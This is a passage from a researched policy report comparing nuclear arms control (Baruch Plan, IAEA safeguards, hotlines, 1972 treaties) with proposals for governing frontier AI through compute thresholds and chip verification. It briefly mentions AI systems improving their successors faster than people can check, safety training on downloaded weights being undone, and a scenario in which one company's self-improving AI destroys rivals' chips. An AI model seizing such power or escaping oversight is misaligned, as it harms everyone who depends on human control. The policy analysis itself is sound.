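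Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey raw materials | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Give them up at the end | Destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Violations | Punishment without a veto | Each country's own laws apply, and the Security Council veto remains |

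Gromyko's plan would have ended the American nuclear monopoly before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Baruch objected most to the Security Council veto, which was probably the least important point in dispute. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever the Council did.

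On 30 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention amounted to a refusal. The commission lasted until 1952, according to the blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but does not own them.

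### Why the plan failed

Wallace blamed the order of the plan's steps. He told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bombers. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the process.

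Let B be what the Soviet Union would gain from a completed plan, L what it would lose if the United States withdrew after the survey, and p the chance that the United States would finish. Joining pays on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, that is, when

p > L/(B + L).

If the possible loss is twice the gain, Moscow needs more than a two-in-three chance that Washington will complete its part. Washington could not accept Gromyko's sequence for the same reason, since it would have shifted the risk to the United States. If the two sides traded concessions in ten equal steps, and either could stop when the other failed to match it, each would risk only a tenth of the possible loss at a time. The threshold would then fall to one in six. But some concessions are hard to divide. Disclosing the location of a country's only large reactor, for example, gives an attacker most of the information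 it needs.

A better order of steps would not have solved the problem of inspecting a closed society. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, and their visits could have given the United States a list of targets. The fear of attack had some basis, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

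Stalin was also determined to have a bomb. After August 1945 he committed the Soviet Union fully to building one, and Soviet scientists tested their first four years later. Gromyko said decades afterwards he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either.

The evidence on American sincerity is mixed. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan, but historians doubt that Baruch did. He preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, was telling officials that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, and he believed that the United States and its allies could corner the world's supply of uranium. Washington's lead was smaller and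 shorter than it thought. Two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the United States had only about seven bombs in early 1946, while one war plan assumed 196.

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the plan's failure on countries' resistance to giving up sovereignty, even when doing so would benefit humanity. This is true of both governments but leaves out how unequal the plan's first steps were. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had several reasons to fail, each sufficient on its own. Stalin's ambitions and his refusal of inspectors probably mattered most because, unlike the order of steps, Washington could not have changed them. Nobody can be sure, since Washington never offered him a more balanced order.

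### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe rely mainly on other historians, especially Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and add some published documents. They did little new archival research, and they acknowledge that historians have written less about the Soviet side. Their account of arguments in Washington is therefore better supported than their account of Stalin's thinking. They also warn that this is only one case, so they focus more on how officials reasoned than on the plan's failure.

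Zaidi and Dafoe find it encouraging that such a radical plan became official policy. Fear of the bomb and a terrible war had made people willing to consider ideas they would normally have dismissed. But support was fragile. News of Soviet spying weakened it in early 1946, and by mid-1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to leave the talks. Secrecy made matters worse, since Groves could win arguments by claiming to know things his opponents did not. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless doubt that better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement.

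Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) list many ways in which AI differs from atomic energy. They point out that AI has private developers and wide economic uses, and that it is harder to check what other countries are doing with it. A country that can always retaliate gains little from more nuclear weapons, but nobody knows of a similar point beyond which better AI stops being useful. They also thought the great powers' interests were less sharply opposed in 2021 than in 1946, which is harder to believe after four years of American chip controls.

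*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that other scholars mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. It also notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control in 2024.

### Which AI work is dangerous in itself

The consultants' test is whether an activity solves one of the main problems of making the weapon, whatever its operator intends. The table shows how this test applies to AI.

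| Atomic energy in 1946 | Rough AI equivalent | Dangerous in itself? | Would unauthorised work be easy to recognise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining uranium | Making advanced AI chips | Yes | Yes, since few factories can do it |
| Making plutonium | Very large training runs | Yes | Often, because they need large data centres |
| Research on explosives | Automated AI research | Yes | No, it can look like ordinary computing |
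| Power from denatured fuel | Running a capable model with safeguards | It depends on the safeguards | No |
| Medical tracers | Small, specialised models | Usually not | It would need no authorisation |

Chip fabrication is the best place to look for a "red light", but an authority would have difficulty owning it. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials. Uranium also had few commercial uses in 1946, whereas AI chips already have many. An authority would also have to take over TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Governments could more easily leave the factories with their owners and keep a register of where the chips go.

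For AI training, the warning could be any unapproved run above a fixed size, such as the 10^27 operations in MacAskill's draft. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. If they halved the amount needed every year, after three years a run one-eighth the size of the limit would produce a model that once required the full amount. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous atomic work to move, and wanted the authority to do research so that it would know when. An AI authority would need similar expertise and the power to lower the limit.

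Automated AI research is the hardest activity to fit into the consultants' plan. It is dangerous because AI systems could improve their successors faster than people could check the results. To detect it, inspectors would have to check how companies were using their chips, and the consultants had designed their whole plan to avoid that kind of inspection.

Like the denaturing of nuclear fuel, an AI model's safeguards can be undone. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who download its weights can often train it to comply again. This usually takes far less work than the two or three years the consultants counted on. A model that is safe on its developer's servers may therefore be dangerous once anyone can download it.

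Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly on superintelligence. Chips and the largest training runs would be sensible targets, but automated research would still need closer inspection.

### Who moves first in AI

MacAskill's project follows much the same sequence as Baruch's plan. Other countries would stop their largest training runs while an American-led group went on to build AGI. China could reasonably fear that the group would build it first and then change the terms. Beijing already regards calls for slower development as an attempt to preserve American dominance, much as Moscow regarded Baruch's plan. If China asked the United States to shut down its largest data centres before inspections began, Washington would have the same objection it had to Gromyko's proposal.

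Countries can make concessions in small steps more easily with chips than with atomic secrets. The United States and China could each place a tenth of their AI chips under monitoring, check that the other had done the same, and then continue. This would preserve the American advantage in chips, so China might also want the United States to relax export controls at each step. Model weights can't be handed over so gradually, because a complete copy gives the other side everything at once.

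In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, whereas China and several American companies are already near the frontier in AI. This makes a bargain easier in one respect. If China is only six or seven months behind in models, the United States has a smaller lead to give up than it thought it had in 1946, and both countries have frontier work they could limit on the same day. Zaidi and Dafoe think equal military power might have made an even exchange easier to find in 1946. But the United States and China are far from equal in chips, and officials may still think a short lead is worth protecting if they expect AI to improve very quickly.

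Having several companies near the frontier makes the bargain harder. Truman's government owned the bombs and plants it was offering to give up. Today, an American company that stopped alone could lose customers to another American company, so the US government would have to bind all American companies at once, and the Chinese government would have to do the same with Chinese companies.

The companies would probably not sign the treaty. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that UN bodies often resist giving private firms a direct role. Barnard and colleagues expected their authority to license governments, which would then deal with private groups at home. An AI authority could work the same way if both governments had enough power over their companies.

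## The International Atomic Energy Agency and its inspections

After the American plan of 1946 failed, governments settled for inspection, and people who want an international agency for AI often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Its inspectors are good at noticing when a country moves declared nuclear material, but they have more trouble finding undeclared material and can't force a country to stop a violation. The United States and China keep their weapons programmes outside the system, so the agency offers limited guidance on how the two could check each other.

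### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By late 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested nuclear weapons, so American secrecy was no longer keeping the technology from other countries. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their uranium to a new agency, which would supply it to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming.

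The agency opened in 1957 but never became an important supplier of reactors or fuel, because countries mostly bought them directly from the United States and other exporters. It was more useful for checking that the buyers used them only for peaceful purposes. At first its inspectors covered only particular reactors and batches of fuel, so a country could run an inspected reactor beside an uninspected one. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this kind, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

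The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended inspection to all the nuclear material in most countries. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and members that have the technology promise to help them obtain it. All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. A member can leave with three months' notice.

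*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* relays a RAND argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Countries without the bomb had their own reason to join, since inspections gave them some evidence that their neighbours weren't building one either.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A country first declares what nuclear material it has, where the material is kept and how each plant is laid out. It must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and supply the design before any nuclear material arrives.

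The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a shop keeps track of stock. At the end of each period the operator measures what is there and calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 230 kg left. If the operator finds 229 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. A small difference is normal, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks inside pipes. In a big plant, though, even a small percentage is a lot of plutonium. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg.

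Inspectors can't measure everything every week, so they put seals on containers and install cameras. An unbroken seal is good evidence that nobody has opened a container since the last measurement. During visits, they compare a plant's records with the country's reports, count items, measure some of them, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium.

Inspectors choose which items to check at random so that the operator can't know which ones to leave genuine. For example, if 5 of 100 fuel assemblies are dummies, inspectors who test 13 at random have about a 51% chance of finding at least one. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists dummy fuel among the tricks a country might use. A country might also falsify its records, or borrow material from another plant while the inspectors are visiting.

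If the inspectors can't resolve a problem, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the IAEA's full membership elects the other 22 for two years. The Board can find a country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the IAEA, can impose sanctions or authorise force. The five nuclear-weapon states are the Council's permanent members, and any of them can veto its decisions.

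### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a country to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a nuclear explosion, and uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. By this measure, the 80 kg error at the large plant would be enough for ten bombs.

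"Timely detection" means noticing a diversion before the country can turn the material into a weapon. The table compares the IAEA glossary's estimates of how long it takes to make a bomb's metal parts with the standard detection goals in an older edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
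| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A country that diverted plutonium metal could therefore finish the weapon parts before inspectors detected the diversion, even if they met their one-month goal. The estimates assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, so a less prepared country would take longer.

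A bomb can be made with less material than the IAEA's significant quantity. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy's own figure for plutonium is 4 kg, half the IAEA's 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The IAEA's figure is partly an administrative choice, but it rests on physics that doesn't change. Its values for uranium have stayed the same since 1980.

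### What inspectors missed in Iraq and found in North Korea

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before 1991 inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material without finding a violation. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much broader powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited for years. Ordinary inspections had covered only agreed points in declared buildings, and Iraq's accounts balanced because it had never recorded the secret material in them.

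In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol to deal with this weakness. A country that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, the manufacture of important equipment such as centrifuges, and research that doesn't yet use nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can stay out.

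The IAEA did better with North Korea. In 1992 the country declared it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, and had done so only once. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times and probably had more plutonium than it declared. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production but broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. The inspectors had given other governments more than ten years' warning, but those governments never agreed on a response that worked.

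### Iran since June 2025

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its programme and accepted closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although IAEA reports still showed Iran complying, and Iran later began to exceed the limits.

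On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the attacks, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities, though Iran would need to enrich it further to reach the usual weapons grade of about 90%.

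Nobody outside Iran can now say where all of its enriched uranium is. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the agency has never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

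On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", while its president offered to accept verification as part of a wider agreement.

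Until the war, the agency's accounting worked well enough to estimate Iran's stock to a tenth of a kilogram. But it depends on unbroken checks, so inspectors who return after eighteen months will have to measure everything again and trace whatever is missing. Other governments may also notice that Israel bombed facilities that Iran had declared and opened to inspectors, while nobody has bombed North Korea since it left the treaty. The comparison is a little unfair, because North Korea could already retaliate without nuclear weapons, but it gives countries another reason to refuse inspectors.

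These cases also complicate the earlier formula for deterring cheating, because being caught matters only if somebody responds. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a violation, and the Security Council then has a 50% chance of acting, the country faces only a 45% chance of punishment. That is too low to deter a country that would gain as much from cheating as it would lose from punishment.

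### How many chips make a significant quantity

The nearest thing to a significant quantity for AI is the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run. Suppose governments want to detect any run of 10^26 operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, required companies to report. Take chips that can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and assume that they achieve 40% of that for 90 days. Each chip does

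10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations,

so the run needs 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21), or about 32,000 chips.

The 32,000 chips needed for the run are a small share of those that exist. Colossus, with 200,000 chips, could have finished the run in about two weeks, and companies have built larger systems since. If China's roughly two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 were a tenth of the world's stock, the world had about 20 million, and the run would need 0.16% of them. Even the lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China, 290,000, is nine times what the run would need.

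Inspectors could detect missing chips by sampling, as they do with nuclear fuel. If China declared two million chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them, checking about 185 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes each chip has a serial number that nobody can fake. Smuggled chips would not be in the declaration, so sampling would miss them, just as the IAEA missed Iraq's secret uranium.

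An AI agency would also need continuous monitoring at the largest sites. Monthly visits would be frequent enough to catch a 90-day training run, but they could easily miss a two-week run on a system the size of Colossus.

Better algorithms make the threshold harder to maintain. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to match the original 10^26 run at that rate of improvement and at a slower one.

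| Years from now | Halving every 12 months | Halving every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 16,000 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,400 |

At the faster rate, a training run that takes a very large data centre today would fit into a modest one within three years. The estimate covers models up to 2023 and is quite uncertain, and faster chips would reduce the size of the data centre needed further. By contrast, no improvement in bomb design would let a country make a bomb from a few grams of plutonium.

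In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest having experts revise the threshold regularly, lowering it whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less computing. The European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament. An international agency would have more trouble, because each reduction would bring more companies and countries under inspection, and some of them would object.

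A limit on the size of a data centre also has to be consistent with the limit on training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite two limits often proposed, 10^20 operations a second for a data centre and 10^25 operations for a training run. A data centre just below its limit, running at 40% of capacity, could reach the training limit in under three days.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would need to know how chips are used as well as where they are, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. In a 2023 design by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, chips would occasionally save a copy of part of the model they were working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training, and the inspectors would check that copies from a random sample of chips matched it. This could reveal an undeclared training run without anyone watching every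 calculation, but only if the owner couldn't tamper with the chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe eleven measures, most of them from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some would track chips from the factory to the data centre, and others would change the chips themselves. With "offline licensing", for example, a chip would stop after a set amount of work unless the regulator issued a new code. Although one co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, the researchers acknowledge that some of the measures are not ready, especially those that need new hardware. The millions of chips already in use would also lack these controls.

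The most optimistic estimates come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who earlier wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence, in the strict sense, until 2040. According to a forum summary of the interview, about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

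These are estimates, not trial results. Even if the 99% figure is right, the remaining 1% of a world stock of 20 million would be 200,000 chips, six times as many as the 10^26 run needs. The plan's supporters answer that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with open projects. This is a good answer if the danger is falling behind in the race, but weaker if a single model with a certain level of ability is dangerous by itself.

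Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that verifying a complete ban would be "technically almost impossible" because advanced work may be secret, the technology spreads quickly and many people use it. His argument applies best to everyday AI, since very large training runs are harder to hide.

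At present, governments could probably find most large data centres and count the chips in them if the owners cooperated. The evidence that they could check how a rival was using those chips is much weaker because it consists mainly of designs.

### Proposals for an AI agency

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in May 2023. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. According to the proposal, as quoted in Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict how widely companies deployed a model. The power to restrict deployment would make it stronger than the IAEA, which can only report what it finds.

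Altman returned to the idea in October 2026. On 19 October, the technology news outlet The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that he had told OpenAI's staff about three ways the race to superintelligence might end. Several other outlets summarised the report, including Correio do Estado in *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível*.

His first option was an agency like the IAEA, which would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor computing use worldwide. The second, the "Demis plan", was a version of Demis Hassabis's CERN for AI that would merge the leading laboratories or put them under one organisation. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", a company would build AI that could improve itself and gain enough power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on. The name refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has used destroying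 all such chips as an example.

According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, Altman favoured the agency and said of the third option, "Obviously I think that one's terrible". But he told staff that OpenAI couldn't afford to lose ground to its competitors. Inc. Russia adds that he complained that workable proposals for limiting the speed of development were lacking, and that OpenAI plans to choose its position within a year. Like the governments in the assurance game, a company that waits for an agency before slowing down will race until it expects the others to stop.

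OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) compares it to FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, and says it should start in late 2026 or early 2027. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from competition. The companies can start this body without China's participation, but it then can't tell the US government what Chinese laboratories are doing.

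Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "pause button" that would block training runs above a threshold, using controls built into the chips, a global register, and legal limits on production and sales. Kokotajlo's plan has no central regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did. If the deal collapsed, a country could disable the chips its rival had added since the deal began, either by using a remote switch or by destroying data centres built in third countries. According to the summary, American data centres might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

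This would avoid the Security Council's veto, since the injured country could respond on its own. It would also give each government a way to cripple its rival's newest data centres during an ordinary dispute. Neither is likely to accept that without very strong safeguards against misuse.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A ban would be simpler to police than a licensing system in one respect, because inspectors who found a very large training run wouldn't have to decide whether it was safe enough. But governments would have to keep lowering the limit on the size of training runs as algorithms improved, and they would give up benefits from better AI that a licensing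 agency could allow.

### What comparative studies have found

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports, then followed their references. The works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

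Most of the analyses that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. They cite the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development and the role of private companies. They also note that governments don't agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify approaches that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

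Her conclusion is reasonable, but her method favours it. She included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so she was less likely to include researchers who think the comparison is useless. The review is better evidence of how scholars use the comparison than of whether an AI agency would work.

Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements on dual-use technologies. They examined each agreement's purpose and powers, how its members make decisions, and what happened when a country broke the rules.

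| Agreement | Main way of checking | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspections | Iran's secret programme |
| START treaties on nuclear arms | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia stopped inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspections, including after an accusation | Syria used chemical weapons |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Members share information | Accusations that Russia blocked updates |
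| Biological Weapons Convention | No formal inspections | A secret Soviet programme |

They conclude that verification is essential, mainly because the biological weapons treaty has none and did not reveal the Soviet programme, which defectors exposed. They also find that agreements give technically advanced countries extra influence, attract members by sharing benefits and have to adapt as technology changes. Inspections can also expose companies' secrets, which is partly why the United States rejected a plan for verifying the biological weapons treaty.

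Five cases can't prove that inspections cause compliance, because governments may accept inspections more readily when they have less to hide. Inspectors also missed Iran's programme until the opposition group exposed it. But the biological treaty is still a useful warning for AI, because laboratories, like data centres, can do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment.

### Copying, companies and the great powers

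One objection to an AI agency is that software is easy to copy. When plutonium is stolen, the accounts show that material is missing, but nothing is missing after a thief copies a model. The agency would therefore have to inspect the chips and the training, and require strong security for the finished model. Late detection would also do much more harm than it does with uranium, which governments can sometimes still recover.

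The IAEA inspects many reactors owned by companies, so private ownership need not prevent AI inspections. The agency makes its agreement with the government, which requires the companies to cooperate. It has also learned to protect their secrets. In the 1980s the owners of centrifuge plants feared that inspectors would learn how the machines worked. Governments agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year, at about two hours' notice, to look for signs of forbidden enrichment. AI inspectors could count chips and check records without seeing a model's weights. AI companies would still object more strongly than power companies do, because a frontier model is worth far more to a competitor than a reactor's fuel records.

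The hardest objection to the IAEA as a precedent for AI is that the great powers exempted themselves from mandatory inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards only at facilities they choose to offer, and their agreements let them withdraw material from safeguards. Most other countries had far less to hide from inspectors, and many had no nuclear industry at all. With AI, the countries that most need checking are the United States and China, which are both among the five.

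The United States and China could copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty by keeping frontier AI for themselves and offering other countries access to chips and models in return for restraint. Hatz describes two proposals that borrow from this approach, "Chips for Peace" and "NPT+". Such a treaty might reduce the number of countries that could cause a disaster, but it would not change the race between the United States and China. If they wanted to limit each other, they could still use the IAEA's accounting, seals and random checks. They would need their own way to respond to a breach, because either could veto action by the UN Security Council.

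## Hotlines, incident agreements and arms limits between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with each other directly rather than relying on the IAEA to check their weapons. They agreed on a hotline in 1963, and on rules for warships and limits on missiles in 1972. The United States and China have begun with a message channel for AI, but by early December 2026 neither had announced that the channel was working.

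### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, and a tougher message arrived before they had replied. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August.

The hotline was a set of teletype machines, though it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. The two sides communicated in writing, each in its own language, because this left less room for mistranslation or a hasty answer. Operators sent test messages every hour, so the machines were always staffed.

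Both governments encrypted the messages with a commercial Norwegian machine so that neither had to reveal how it protected its other secrets. The machine scrambled each message with a separate paper tape of random characters. Nobody can break such a cipher if the tapes are truly random and the operators never reuse them.

The hotline first proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson told Moscow that carrier aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. Soviet ships nearby might otherwise have mistaken the flight for an attack. But leaders can also lie over a hotline. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

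### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972. It banned shining searchlights at a ship's bridge and simulating attacks, such as by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Pilots were not to perform aerobatics over ships. Captains had to use flags, lights or sound to warn nearby ships of actions such as launching aircraft. Governments also had to give three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

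The agreement required each side to reveal only what it was about to do, and did not limit how many ships either navy built or where on the high seas it sent them. Soviet negotiators had wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so the agreement required a ship watching another to stay far enough away to avoid a collision.

Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review the past year's incidents, and naval attachés handled complaints between meetings. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American officials counted more than 100 dangerous incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. But the agreement didn't end deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

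### The 1972 limits and national technical means

On 26 May 1972, a day after the naval agreement, Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements on nuclear forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 defensive missiles each, later cut to one site. It limited defences because a country with good ones might think it could strike first and survive the reply, so its rival would build more missiles to get through. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

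The Soviet Union refused to let inspectors onto its territory, so it and the United States checked each other's compliance from outside, using their own satellites and sensors (known as national technical means). Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide forbidden work from them, but neither had to reveal more than a satellite could see.

This worked for large objects that took a long time to build. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied any violation until 1989, when it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 to build broader missile defences.

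A more serious flaw was that the freeze counted launchers, because satellites could see them, but not the warheads on each missile. The United States kept 1,054 land-based launchers, but by 1975 it had put three warheads on each of 550 missiles, for a total of 2,154 land-based warheads. The Soviet Union also began fitting several warheads to its missiles.

A freeze on AI chips would have the same flaw, and it would probably matter more. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show how efficiently a developer trains its models. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, the same chips could do about 180 times as much useful training after five years, whereas the launchers in the American example carried about twice as many warheads.

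### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China set up a presidential hotline in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but President Jiang Zemin would not take President Bill Clinton's call for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American ambassador had trouble reaching anyone in the Chinese government for about the first twelve hours.

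The US and Chinese defence ministries added their own hotline in 2008. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his counterpart, and China refused. China had already suspended several sets of military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

Better equipment would not have fixed this. Chinese officers may lack permission to speak until their leaders settle on a position, and Beijing also stops talks to show displeasure. Some Chinese officials have reportedly compared hotlines to giving a speeding driver a seat belt, because they think American forces would operate closer to China if they felt safer.

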